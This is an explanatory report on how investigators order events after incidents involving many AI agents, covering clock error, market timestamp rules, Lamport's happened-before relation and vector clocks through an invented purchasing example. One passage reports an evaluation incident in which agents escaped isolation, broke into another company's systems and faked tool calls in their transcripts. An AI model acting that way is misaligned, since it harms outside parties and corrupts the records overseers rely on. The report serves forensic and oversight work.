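# Reconstructing causal order in incidents involving many interacting AI agents

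## The three questions, the basic terms and an example incident

Reconstructing causal order means working out, after something has gone wrong, which events came first, which could have influenced which, and which changed the outcome. The task comes up wherever many machines act at the same time and each keeps its own records. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport pointed out in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* that it is sometimes impossible to say which of two events in a network of computers happened first. The problem now also arises with AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps towards a goal. Companies run them in groups, where they exchange messages, share files and place orders, often faster than a person could follow.

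*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for keeping evidence about groups of interacting AI agents, reports that such groups already work in areas including finance, software supply chains and security operations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly causes harm. It cites a draft EU code of practice under which AI companies would report the "chain of events" behind a serious incident, along with an analysis of its root cause. When the paper was written, the EU had not described how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

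### Agents, events, logs and clock error

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, notes that "AI agent" has no generally accepted definition. It lists some typical properties instead: an agent can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so, acts on the world with little or no human mediation, and behaves as if it were pursuing an objective. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also requires memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, which rules out a bare language model that starts afresh each time. The properties common to both are enough for an investigation, so in this report an **agent** is a program, today usually built on a language model, that receives a goal and decides which actions to take towards it.

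An agent chooses its steps while it runs, so investigators can't tell from the code alone which steps it took and need the records. In a conventional program, an engineer can read the possible steps in the code.

An **event** is one step by one agent that a record captures or could capture, such as reading a file, sending a message or calling a tool (an outside program that the agent can use, like a browser or a payment service). The investigator chooses how finely to divide the activity into events. Lamport allowed an event to be anything from a single machine instruction to the run of a whole subprogram. For convenience, *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, Schwarz and Mattern's survey of the field that followed from Lamport's work, treats every event as having zero duration. But a language model may take many seconds to compose a message, so the investigator has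 to decide which moment counts as sending it.

A **log** is the record of events that a system keeps as it runs. Ezell and colleagues want an agent's log to hold all its inputs and outputs: the instructions it received, the web pages it read, the reasoning it wrote down and the actions it took. They also want details that place each entry in context, including a timestamp and identifiers for the session and the model.

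A timestamp is the time that a local clock showed when the system recorded the event. It is a reading from an instrument, and the instrument can be off. **Clock error** is the difference between what the clock shows and the true time at that moment, where "true" means some agreed reference such as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC):

clock error = stamped time − true time

A clock with an error of +30 milliseconds is ahead, so it stamps an event that happens at 40 milliseconds as 70. Errors grow if nobody corrects them. For ordinary crystal-controlled clocks, Lamport gives a rate accurate to about one part in a million. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so such a clock can gain or lose about 86 milliseconds a day. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions could end the day more than 170 milliseconds apart. Computers usually correct their clocks over a network, which reduces the error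 but doesn't eliminate it.

### Why several agents are harder to investigate than one program

A program that does one thing at a time produces its events in a single sequence, so an investigator hardly needs a clock to order them. The same is largely true of a single AI agent. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, found that an examiner can often use the log of one session to trace a user's request through the agent's written reasoning to the tool it called. Some doubt remains about why the agent acted as it did, because language models can respond differently to the same input. Even a complete reconstruction of the input therefore does not guarantee a unique explanation of the output.

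When an incident involves several agents, each has its own sequence of steps, and the investigator has to fit these sequences together. Schwarz and Mattern assume that the machines share no common clock and that their local clocks do not agree perfectly. Messages take varying times to arrive, and two steps that do not depend on each other may happen in either order, with different results. The same agents can therefore succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next because one message was slightly slower. Wang (2026), who presents a tool for tracing such failures in *AgentTrace*, adds that errors cascade from agent to agent, that some dependencies between agents are hidden, and that the logs are long.

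All of this occurred in a single incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills with many agents that it had meant to keep isolated from one another. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, and some later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They had other AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

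The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but none for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those. They searched for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spread the remaining actions evenly between these fixed points. To test the method, they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was around 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. METR acknowledges that the tests favour stretches where known times lie close together. Elsewhere, an estimate could be hours out. The method is good under the circumstances and sufficient for establishing what the agents were doing on a given morning, but it cannot determine which of two agents acted first when both acted within the same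 few seconds.

The investigators also could not take every entry at face value, because some of the agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. The fakes it found were small trials and easy to spot. Sardianos and colleagues build their whole design around the danger that "the record is produced by the suspects".

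Separate ownership makes reconstruction harder. Sardianos and colleagues observe that when agents from several organisations work together, no party holds the whole record. In the July case the agents were all OpenAI's, but the machines they broke into were not. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. The next day, after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials, it concluded that this activity and the breach were probably connected. OpenAI had records of what the agents did and Hugging Face had records of the intrusion, but nobody compared them for about a week.

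### Three different questions

*What came first?* This is a question about time. With perfect clocks and complete logs, sorting the entries by timestamp would answer it.

*What could have influenced what?* One agent's action can affect another's only if something carries the effect between them, such as a message or a file that one agent writes and the other reads. *Why Logical Clocks are Easy*, an article for programmers, gives the example of a dinner plan. Alice suggests dinner, Bob says yes, and Chris later asks to come along. A path of messages leads from Alice's suggestion to Bob's answer and on to Chris's request, so her suggestion could have influenced both. The path shows only that influence was possible, since Chris may have been about to invite himself anyway. Investigators can trace such paths without knowing the time of each event, for example with the counters known as vector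 clocks.

*What made the difference?* An event made the difference if the outcome would not have occurred without it, which is roughly what lawyers call a but-for cause. No log of the incident can contain the answer, because the question is about events that never took place. Someone has to argue for an answer or rerun the system without the event.

People easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another, because some of the answers imply others. An event that made a difference to the outcome must have had some route to it, and an event with a route to the outcome must have come before it. But an event can come before the outcome without having a route to it, and can have a route to it without the outcome depending on that event.

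The July case has an example of the first gap. The agents' main message board was not their first. Some agents had begun exchanging messages elsewhere in the same software by 17:00 UTC on 8 July, and another agent set up the main board roughly five hours later. The order is not in dispute, but METR found, from transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, that this agent did not know about the first board. An investigator who had only the two times would very likely have inferred that the first board led to the second, because the agents were of the same kind, they were using the same software on the same day, and the later board looks exactly like a copy of the earlier one.

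Sardianos and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into what happened, what caused it and who is accountable. Their first question covers both the sequence of events and the possible routes between them. Courts and regulators decide who is accountable, and each question has its own standard of evidence. A court can hold a company liable for its agent's order only after someone has established what the agent did, but the technical findings do not determine liability.

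### An invented incident

The following incident is invented and small enough to check by hand. It includes misleading timestamps, an influence that passes through a file, and a backup that never had to act.

Four agents handle a company's purchasing. R does research and writes the quantity to buy into a shared file. W is a backup for R. T places the orders, and M approves them. Each agent timestamps its events with its own clock, and all times are in milliseconds after noon.

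The company needs 1,000 units. At 40, R writes 10,000 to the file by mistake, and the file system saves this as version 7. At 50, W reads the file, finds 10,000 already there and does nothing. If the figure had not been there, W would have written 10,000 itself. At 70, T reads version 7, and at 90 it asks M for permission to order. The request reaches M at 95, M approves it at 110, and the approval reaches T at 115. At 150, T orders 10,000 units.

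| Agent | Event | True time (ms) | Stamped time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Writes 10,000 to the file as version 7 | 40 | 70 |
| W | Reads the file, finds 10,000, does nothing | 50 | 55 |
| T | Reads version 7 | 70 | 50 |
| T | Asks M for permission | 90 | 70 |
| M | Receives the request | 95 | 95 |
| M | Approves | 110 | 110 |
| T | Receives the approval | 115 | 95 |
| T | Orders 10,000 units | 150 | 130 |

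M's clock is exact. R's is 30 milliseconds ahead, W's is 5 ahead and T's is 20 behind. Errors this size are ordinary. An uncorrected clock that runs fast by one part in a million gains 30 milliseconds in a little over eight hours. These errors are also tiny next to those in the July case. The whole invented incident, from R's mistake to T's order, takes 110 milliseconds, so reconstructed times with a median error of 12 seconds would not help put its events in order.

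The logs contain only the stamps, so an investigator would not see the column of true times. The stamps put T's read at 50 and R's write at 70, which would mean that T read version 7 of the file 20 milliseconds before R created it. An investigator who trusted the stamps and overlooked the version number would conclude that T read the file before R made its mistake, and would look elsewhere for the source of the 10,000.

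## What timestamps show, and how accurate market rules require clocks to be

In the invented purchasing incident, the logs put T's read of the file at 50 and R's write at 70, although R wrote first. Nobody tampered with the logs, and neither clock was broken. An investigator can infer only a range of possible times from a timestamp. The width of that range depends on the clock and isn't recorded in the timestamp.

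### Granularity, accuracy and traceability

The granularity of a timestamp is the smallest unit in which the system writes it. A log that records whole seconds gives the same timestamp to every event within the same second, so nobody can order those events by timestamp. Accuracy is how close the clock is to the correct time, and it doesn't depend on the number of digits. A server may write timestamps to nine decimal places from a clock that is four minutes slow.

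The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ran into this difference when it examined a plan for a national record of trading in shares and options. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the National Market System Plan* (2016) gives an example with two brokers, A and B, whose clocks may each be off by 50 milliseconds. B's event happens 99 milliseconds before A's. If B's clock is 50 milliseconds ahead and A's is 50 behind, A's event still gets the earlier stamp, by 1 millisecond. Writing the stamps in microseconds would only add digits to the wrong answer. (The SEC's footnote has A's clock ahead and B's behind, which would actually preserve the right order. The slip doesn't affect the argument.)

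Fine granularity does help when one clock stamps all the events. The clock's error is almost the same for two events a moment apart, so if their stamps differ, the order is right. This can fail when a machine corrects its clock. The SEC found that some exchanges "slew" a clock, running it slightly fast or slow until the error is gone, and others "step" it, changing the time at once. If a clock steps back by 3 milliseconds, an event just after the step can get an earlier stamp than an event just before it.

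Traceability means being able to show afterwards how a clock was tied to the reference time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets the clock rules for EU financial markets, requires trading venues and their members to document the design of their timing systems and review them at least once a year. They must also be able to identify the exact point where the system applies a timestamp and show that this point stays the same. For an AI agent, that point can matter more than the clock's accuracy, because the agent may take many seconds to write a single message.

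The regulation also requires clocks to follow UTC from an officially listed timing centre. Firms may instead take UTC from a satellite system, provided that they remove any offset. GPS time, for example, omits leap seconds and is 18 seconds ahead of UTC. Machines that all followed raw GPS time would agree with one another but be 18 seconds ahead of records kept in UTC.

### How far apart two stamps must be

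Suppose that every clock stays within *e* of the true time, in either direction. An event with the stamp *s* then happened somewhere between *s* − *e* and *s* + *e*. Now take two events on different clocks, with an earlier stamp *s*₁ and a later stamp *s*₂. The event with the stamp *s*₁ happened at *s*₁ + *e* at the latest, and the event with the stamp *s*₂ happened at *s*₂ − *e* at the earliest. The stamps fix the order only if *s*₁ + *e* is less than *s*₂ − *e*, or in other words if

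*s*₂ − *s*₁ > 2*e*

If the two clocks have different tolerances, the sum of those tolerances replaces 2*e*. When a log truncates timestamps to a unit *g*, an event may have happened almost *g* later than its stamp, so the stamps must differ by at least 2*e* + *g* to show which event came first. For example, if two telephone orders are stamped in whole seconds by clocks accurate to within one second, their stamps must be at least three seconds apart.

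Both clocks are well within the tolerance of 50 milliseconds. With that tolerance, R's write (stamp 70) could have happened at any time from 20 to 120, and T's read (stamp 50) at any time from 0 to 100. These ranges overlap from 20 to 100, which includes both true times, 40 and 70. The stamps would have to be more than 100 milliseconds apart to fix the order, but they are only 20 apart. They are therefore no evidence that T read the file before R wrote to it, and an investigator who knows the tolerance would leave the order open.

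The earliest timestamp in the logs is 50 and the latest is 130, a spread of only 80 milliseconds. At this tolerance, the timestamps cannot show which of two events came first if the events were stamped by different agents' clocks. Only the order within each agent's own log is still known: T read the file, asked for permission, received the approval and placed the order, and M received the request before approving it.

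R's write and T's read were actually 30 milliseconds apart. If each clock had a tolerance *e* under 15 milliseconds, the timestamps would be in the right order, but an investigator might not be able to confirm it. A tolerance under 7.5 milliseconds would guarantee that they could, because the clock errors can shrink the recorded gap by up to 2*e*, and the recorded gap must still exceed 2*e* to establish the order. In general, timestamps are guaranteed to settle the order of two events only if the events were more than four tolerances apart. They may still settle the order of closer events, depending on the clock errors.

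The interval rule also doesn't produce a single ordered list of events. If three events on three different clocks are stamped 0, 60 and 120 milliseconds, and the tolerance is 50 milliseconds, the event at 0 certainly came before the event at 120, but the event at 60 could have come before both, after both or between them. Software that merges logs usually sorts them by timestamp, so the result looks like a complete order even when the clocks aren't accurate enough to establish one.

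### Using messages to measure clock error

An investigator can often compare two clocks more precisely than the official tolerance guarantees, because a message can't arrive before it is sent. T and M exchanged two messages, which is enough to estimate the difference between their clocks.

Suppose T's clock is *d* milliseconds behind M's. T sent its request when its own clock showed 70, so M's clock then showed 70 + *d*. M's clock showed 95 when the request arrived. The request can't have arrived before T sent it, so 70 + *d* is at most 95, and *d* is at most 25.

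M sent its approval when its clock showed 110. The approval arrived when T's clock showed 95 and M's therefore showed 95 + *d*. This arrival can't have come before 110, so *d* is at least 15. T's clock was between 15 and 25 milliseconds behind M's. (The true figure is 20.)

The remaining uncertainty of 10 milliseconds is the total time the two messages spent travelling. 25 milliseconds passed between the request and the approval by T's clock, and M took 15 milliseconds to decide by its own clock. Faster messages would narrow the range. If T and M had exchanged many messages, the investigator could also narrow it by taking the tightest limits from all of them, as long as neither clock had drifted much or stepped in the meantime.

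Many computers set their clocks over a network with the Network Time Protocol, which uses the same arithmetic and takes the middle of the range as its estimate. The middle is exactly right here because each message took 5 milliseconds. If the request had taken 9 milliseconds and the approval 1, the range would have run from 19 to 29, and its middle would have been off by 4. The range would still have contained the true value, so it is safer for an investigation to report the range.

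These limits depend on the point at which each system timestamps a request. If M's software lets a request wait in a queue before recording its arrival, the range gets wider but stays correct. If T's software records a request only after sending it, the range can be wrong. Sometimes such faults are detectable because the lower limit comes out above the upper one. In that case a clock has stepped, or at least one entry is mistaken or forged, as some were in the July case.

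Measuring T's clock against M's lets the investigator place T's read between 65 and 75 on M's clock. This narrows the range considerably but doesn't settle whether R had already written the wrong figure. R, whose mistake started the incident, wrote to a file and exchanged no messages with T or M, so the investigator can't check its clock in the same way. R's clock may still be off by 50 milliseconds in either direction.

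When nobody has set a tolerance beforehand, investigators have to do this kind of matching across all the records, as they did after the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force had thousands of records from many companies' equipment, and not all of the equipment's clocks were synchronised to the US national standard. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004) describes confirming the times of particular events as a large and sometimes difficult task. The rest of the inquiry depended on this work because lines and generators had failed within seconds of one another. The task force recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronised recorders at every kind of facility whose data a future investigation might need.

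### The tolerances in EU and US law

Financial regulators write clock tolerances into their rules, so anyone who investigates a market event has a starting value for *e*. The EU's earlier rule, Delegated Regulation 2017/574 (RTS 25), allowed an error of 100 microseconds, 1 millisecond or 1 second, depending on the speed and type of trading. In 2024 the EU moved the legal basis for clock synchronisation to Article 22c of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) and extended the duty to organisations that publish trade data, so the Commission had to write a new rule, Delegated Regulation 2025/1155. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 November 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). The new rule's clock provisions have applied since 2 March 2026, when it repealed RTS 25.

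For a trading venue, the tolerance depends on how long its system takes to receive an order, process it and send an acknowledgement. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) set it at 100 microseconds for systems that do this within a millisecond and at 1 millisecond for slower ones. The same limits apply to systematic internalisers, which are firms that regularly fill clients' orders from their own holdings. For a venue's members, the tolerance is 100 microseconds for high-frequency algorithmic trading and 1 second for trading by voice, negotiated trades and requests for quotes that a person has to answer. RTS 25 also set a limit of 1 millisecond for members' other trading, but the annex adopted in June 2025 does not include it.

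The US clock rules are part of the plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database that tracks orders in US shares and options as they are originated, routed, changed, cancelled or executed. The exchanges drafted the plan with FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, and proposed a clock tolerance of 50 milliseconds for every participant. When the SEC approved the plan in November 2016, it cut this to 100 microseconds for the exchanges and FINRA so that regulators could, in the SEC's words, "better sequence order events across multiple exchanges".

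The final tolerances appear in CAT NMS's *Assessment of the Business Clock Synchronization Requirements of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2017), which the exchanges and FINRA submitted through the company they had set up to run the database. Brokers and other firms must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the time kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The tolerance is 1 second for clocks that record only manual orders, or only the time at which a firm divides a completed trade among its clients' accounts. The plan requires timestamps in milliseconds, or in a finer unit if a participant's systems already use one, and the Federal Register (2025) restates this requirement. Timestamps for manual orders need only whole seconds.

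| Clock | Tolerance | Required granularity | Twice the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU venue that responds within 1 ms | 100 µs | 0.1 µs or finer | 200 µs |
| EU venue that responds more slowly | 1 ms | 1 ms or finer | 2 ms |
| EU member, high-frequency trading | 100 µs | 0.1 µs or finer | 200 µs |
| EU member, voice or negotiated trades | 1 s | 1 s or finer | 2 s |
| US exchange | 100 µs | 1 ms, or finer if in use | 200 µs |
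| US firm | 50 ms | 1 ms, or finer if in use | 100 ms |
| US exchange or firm, manual orders | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |

The EU requires its fastest trading venues to record timestamps in units a thousand times smaller than the clock error it allows. The Commission notes that a venue may receive several thousand orders a second. Fine timestamps let the venue keep those orders in sequence even if its clock is 100 microseconds off, because the same clock stamps them all. They don't help put orders from different venues in sequence.

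In the purchasing incident, the closest events recorded by different clocks are 5 milliseconds apart. Clocks accurate to within 1 millisecond, the tolerance for a slower EU venue, would therefore put all eight events in the right order. Clocks that met only the US standard for firms could not establish the order of any two events from different agents, as the 50-millisecond calculation showed.

The 100-microsecond tolerance also requires much more frequent clock corrections than the 50-millisecond one. At Lamport's drift rate of one part in a million, a perfectly set clock takes almost 14 hours to drift by 50 milliseconds, but only 100 seconds to drift by 100 microseconds. SEC staff learned that some exchanges measured their clocks' error every second and others only every fifteen minutes. In fifteen minutes, a clock with that drift rate could gain or lose 900 microseconds, nine times the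 smaller tolerance, so an exchange that checks only that often needs a much steadier clock to be confident of complying.

### The estimate that 50 milliseconds would order 8% of events

SEC staff estimated how many events regulators could put in sequence at a given clock tolerance. They used the agency's MIDAS system, which collects orders, changes, cancellations and trades from the exchanges' data feeds, along with reports of off-exchange trades. The data covered 15 to 19 June 2015 for shares and only 15 June for options. For each event, they found the nearest event, before or after it, in the same security at a different venue. They then applied the interval rule to millions of these pairs, counting an event as impossible to sequence if its nearest neighbour fell within twice the tolerance.

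Regulators could have sequenced 1.31% of events in shares and 6.97% of events in options under the one-second clock tolerance that FINRA then allowed its members. Under the proposed tolerance of 50 milliseconds, they could have sequenced 7.84% and 18.83%. The SEC called this an improvement but concluded that most market events would remain impossible to sequence.

The staff also found that about 97.95% of share events had a neighbour within one second, and 14.44% had one within 5 microseconds. Two events can be ordered reliably only if the gap between them exceeds twice the clock tolerance, so these figures are the results for tolerances of 500 milliseconds and 2.5 microseconds.

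| Tolerance | Gap needed | Share events in sequence | Options events in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 s | 1.31% | 6.97% |
| 500 ms | 1 s | 2.05% | 9% |
| 50 ms | 100 ms | 7.84% | 18.83% |
| 2.5 µs | 5 µs | 85.56% | 96.88% |

Clocks forty times more accurate than the rule for exchanges requires would still leave about one share event in seven without a certain place in the order. More accurate clocks help a great deal, but in a market this busy, no tolerance in either set of rules is tight enough to order nearly all events.

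The 8% figure is the share of events that regulators could place exactly in the full sequence for a security. An event fails the SEC's test if even one neighbour is too close in time, although its order relative to everything half a second away may be clear. The figure is therefore not the share of all pairs of events that regulators could order.

The word "unrelated" is also misleading, because the SEC applied it to any event at a different venue, whether or not one event had prompted the other. If a trading program sold shares on one exchange because it had just seen the price fall on another, the staff's count would treat the two events as unrelated. These are the pairs that an investigator of interacting agents wants to put in order.

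The 8% estimate is too high in one respect, as the SEC acknowledged, because MIDAS did not contain hidden orders, orders placed on alternative trading systems or the messages that pass between brokers before an order reaches an exchange. Adding them would give many events closer neighbours in time and lower the percentage. The estimate is too low in another respect, because it assumes that any two clocks might be at opposite ends of their tolerance. Most of the events in the data came from exchanges, which had measured their clocks' average error at about 36 microseconds, far below 50 milliseconds. The 8% is best taken as what the proposed rule would have guaranteed, and the percentage achieved with the actual clocks may have been a good deal higher.

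Regulators can sequence some events without relying on clocks. A firm must send an order before an exchange can receive it, and the exchange must receive the order before executing it, so regulators can use the identifiers that CAT attaches to orders to sequence the events within each one. The SEC expected this to help sequence some surrounding events too. It does not help with separate orders from different firms, and according to the plan, there would be "no way to definitively sequence" such events within the permitted clock error.

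### Whether 50 milliseconds is good enough

SEC Chair Mary Jo White told the April 2016 meeting on the draft plan that there was "concern about whether 50 milliseconds is the optimal standard", as Markets Media's *Time Stamp Data Usage Central CAT Debate* reported. In *Statement on the Notice of the Joint Industry Plan*, Commissioner Kara Stein (2016) argued from the 8% estimate that regulators would be unable to reconstruct market-wide disruptions, one of the main reasons for building the database. She pointed out that exchanges trading Nasdaq securities already kept their clocks within 100 microseconds, a standard 500 times stricter.

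The final plan's stricter standard for exchanges met only part of Stein's objection. In her *Statement on the Joint Industry Plan on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2016), from the November meeting, she wanted a similar standard at least for alternative trading venues and high-speed algorithmic traders. The SEC instead accepted a clock tolerance of 50 milliseconds for the first phase of reporting and required the exchanges and FINRA to study the matter within six months. The EU has held high-frequency traders to a tolerance of 100 microseconds since RTS 25.

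They answered in May 2017, after a twelve-day public survey in April that drew 143 substantially complete responses. About 60% came from large brokers that expected to report to CAT and 13% from small ones. Based on the survey and their knowledge of their own clocks, they concluded that changing the tolerances was not "necessary or appropriate". They promised to review the tolerances each year, but the first review was due before firms began reporting.

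Stein judged the tolerance by what regulators would need to reconstruct events, while the exchanges judged it by whether it still matched industry standards, which the draft plan had defined by what most brokers already did. By the exchanges' test, 50 milliseconds was demanding for a large minority of firms, since 39% of brokers in an earlier survey had looser tolerances. But current practice is no evidence that regulators can put events in order, and the SEC's own analysis supported Stein on that question. The SEC had also warned that a standard based on majority practice could delay the adoption of better technology.

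The same earlier survey weakens the argument for a single clock tolerance for all firms. About 22% of the brokers kept different tolerances for different systems, ranging from 5 microseconds to one second. The SEC inferred from this that firms pay for accurate clocks where accuracy matters to their business. If so, a strict rule for only the fast systems would burden the industry less than a strict rule for everyone, though it would still add to the cost of CAT.

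The exchanges' clocks record when orders arrive and trades occur, but the programs that decide to place those orders run at the firms, on clocks that may be 500 times less accurate. An investigator can show from timestamps that one firm's program acted before another's only if the timestamps are more than 100 milliseconds apart. For a comparison between a firm and an exchange, the gap must be more than 50.1 milliseconds.

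In April 2026 the SEC reopened the wider design of the CAT database and requested public comment until 22 June. PRIA's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), from a service that summarises US regulations, lists funding, cost control and the handling of customers' data among the request's subjects, but no question about clock accuracy. A later proposal would put CAT under the SEC's direct control, with comments due by 25 January 2027.

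## Happened-before: ordering events by messages instead of clocks

An exchange cannot receive a trade order before a firm sends it, however wrong their clocks are. Lamport turned facts like this into a general method for ordering events. The method ignores the time of day, so clock error can't affect it, but it leaves some pairs of events unordered.

### Lamport's definition

Lamport named the relation "happened before" and wrote it as an arrow. For a group of agents, the definition has three clauses:

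1. If one agent does both *a* and *b*, and does *a* first, then *a* → *b*.
2. If one agent sends a message in event *a* and another agent receives it in event *b*, then *a* → *b*.
3. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

The relation contains only the pairs that these clauses force into it. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

Clause 1 assumes that each agent does one thing at a time, but an AI agent may start five tool calls at once, and its log may list the results in an arbitrary order. Lamport notes that the definition easily extends to a process that splits into several. An investigator can treat each parallel call as a separate agent that receives a message when it starts and sends one when it finishes.

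Clause 2 overrides the timestamps. In the purchasing incident, M's approval happened before its arrival at T, although their stamps are 110 and 95.

Clause 3 joins these links into longer paths. Suppose the file system saves the writer's logical clock with each version of the shared file, so that reading a version counts as receiving a message from its writer. A path then leads from R's write to T's read, T's request, M's approval, and the order for 10,000 units. R's write therefore happened before T's read, despite their stamps, and before the order.

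Concurrent events need not be close together in time. W read the file at 50 and T placed its order at 150, but no path connects the two events in either direction, so they are concurrent. They would still be concurrent if a week had passed between them. An investigator also cannot sort events into groups of concurrent ones, because W's read is concurrent with both T's request and M's receipt of that request, yet the request happened before the receipt. Schwarz and Mattern describe a published method that overlooked this by giving concurrent events the same number. Other researchers found a simple case in which the method missed something it was supposed to detect.

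Lamport later traced the idea to special relativity and to a note by Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas on maintaining duplicate databases. In relativity, two observers can disagree about which of two events came first, unless one event could have affected the other. That order depends on which signals could have travelled between the events, whereas Lamport's depends only on the messages agents actually sent. This suits an investigation, because investigators don't have to work out which messages the agents might have sent.

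### A counter for each agent

To put the relation into practice, Lamport gave each process a counter, which is the simplest kind of logical clock. With every counter starting at 0, the agents follow these rules:

- An agent adds 1 to its counter for each new event.
- Every message carries the sender's counter.
- An agent that receives a message first raises its counter to the number in the message, if that is higher, and then adds 1.

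In the purchasing incident, R's write gets the number 1. W's and T's reads of the file both get 2. T's request gets 3, M's receipt of it 4, M's approval 5, the arrival of the approval 6, and the order 7.

An event always has a higher number than anything that happened before it. To prove this, suppose that *a* → *b*. A chain of steps then leads from *a* to *b*, and each step either goes from one event to the next within an agent or follows a message from sender to receiver. The counter rises by at least 1 within an agent, and the receiver of a message always ends up with a higher number than the message carried. The number therefore rises at every step of the chain, so it is higher at *b* than at *a*. If C(*a*) stands for the number of event *a*, then

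if *a* → *b*, then C(*a*) < C(*b*)

A lower number doesn't always mean "happened before". W's read has the number 2 and T's request has 3, but nothing led from W's read to T's request. No way of giving each event a single number would fix this. If a lower number always meant "happened before", any two concurrent events would need the same number. W's read is concurrent with both T's request and M's receipt of that request, so all three would need the same number. But the request happened before the receipt, so it must have a lower number.

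An investigator can therefore use the counters to rule out some influences. M's approval has the number 5 and T's request has 3, so the approval can't have influenced the request. But the counters can't rule out that W influenced the order, because W's number, 2, is lower than the order's 7, as is R's number, 1.

The counters can also give the wrong sequence in time. If W had read the file at 200, after the order, the read would still be numbered 2, and a list sorted by counter would put it before the request that led to the order.

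Lamport did sort events by counter, and broke ties with any fixed ranking of the processes. W's and T's reads of the file are tied, so the read by the higher-ranked process comes first. He needed this order so that machines competing for a resource, such as permission to change a file, could agree on who goes first. When requests are concurrent, it doesn't matter who goes first as long as all the machines agree. Each machine can work out the same queue from the counters and the ranking, without a central scheduler.

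Such a list is much less useful as evidence. The eight events of the purchasing incident can be ordered in seven ways that respect happened-before, because W's read can go anywhere after R's write. Lamport points out that any such sequence can be produced by some correct set of counters. What took place determines only the happened-before relation, so an investigator who finds W's read just ahead of T's in a sorted log may have learned only that W ranks above T.

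### Vector clocks

To clear W, an investigator has to know which events are in the order's causal past. Each event could carry a list of everything that happened before it, but the lists would grow with every step any agent took. Schwarz and Mattern explain how to shorten them. Each agent's events form a sequence, so a causal past that contains T's third event also contains its first and second. One number per agent can therefore describe the whole list.

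A vector clock is this row of numbers. Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed the general theory separately in the late 1980s, although Schwarz and Mattern mention that database researchers had used similar vectors earlier in the decade. In Mattern's version, every agent starts with a row of zeros and follows these rules:

- For each new event, an agent adds 1 to its own entry.
- Every message carries the sender's whole vector, including the count for the sending itself.
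- An agent that receives a message adds 1 to its own entry, then compares its vector with the one in the message and keeps the larger number for each agent.

With the entries in the order (R, W, T, M), the incident looks like this:

| Event | Stamped time (ms) | Counter | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| R writes version 7 | 70 | 1 | (1,0,0,0) |
| W reads version 7 | 55 | 2 | (1,1,0,0) |
| T reads version 7 | 50 | 2 | (1,0,1,0) |
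| T asks M for permission | 70 | 3 | (1,0,2,0) |
| M receives the request | 95 | 4 | (1,0,2,1) |
| M approves | 110 | 5 | (1,0,2,2) |
| T receives the approval | 95 | 6 | (1,0,3,2) |
| T orders 10,000 units | 130 | 7 | (1,0,4,2) |

One vector is less than another if none of its entries is higher and at least one is lower. R's write, (1,0,0,0), is less than T's order, (1,0,4,2), so R's write is in the order's causal past. W's read, (1,1,0,0), has a higher second entry than the order and a lower third entry, so the two events are concurrent. W could not have influenced the order through any recorded route.

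An investigator can also read this from the order's vector, which counts one event by R, none by W, four by T (including the order itself) and two by M. An investigator who knows which agent each event belongs to needs to compare only one entry. W's read was W's first event, and the order's entry for W is 0, so the read did not happen before the order.

Schwarz and Mattern prove that vector clocks capture happened-before exactly, meaning that *a* → *b* if and only if *a*'s vector is less than *b*'s. If *a* → *b*, everything that happened before *a* also happened before *b*, so no entry in *a*'s vector is higher than the same entry in *b*'s. At least one entry is lower, because *b*'s vector also counts *b* itself and *a*'s does not. Conversely, if *a*'s vector is less than *b*'s, then *b*'s vector counts every event that *a*'s does, because each entry counts an agent's events from the first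 onwards without gaps. Those events include *a*, so *a* → *b*.

The comparison depends on which version of the rules the software follows. In *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*, Fidge had the receiver set the sender's entry one higher than the number in the message, to allow for the time in transit. T's read would then be (2,0,1,0) instead of (1,0,1,0). This version works just as well, but an investigator who merges logs from two systems has to check that both systems count the same way.

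Agents don't have to keep vector clocks while they run. Schwarz and Mattern show that an investigator can compute the vectors afterwards by walking backwards through the logs, if the log entry for each receipt identifies the sending event. From T's order, the walk goes to the arrival of the approval, M's approval, M's receipt of the request, T's request, T's read and R's write. Counting the order itself, that is one event by R, four by T, two by M and none by W, and these counts make up the order's vector. The work grows in proportion to the number of events in the causal past. Faster methods exist if each message carries a single number, the sender's count of its own events.

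### How large a vector clock has to be

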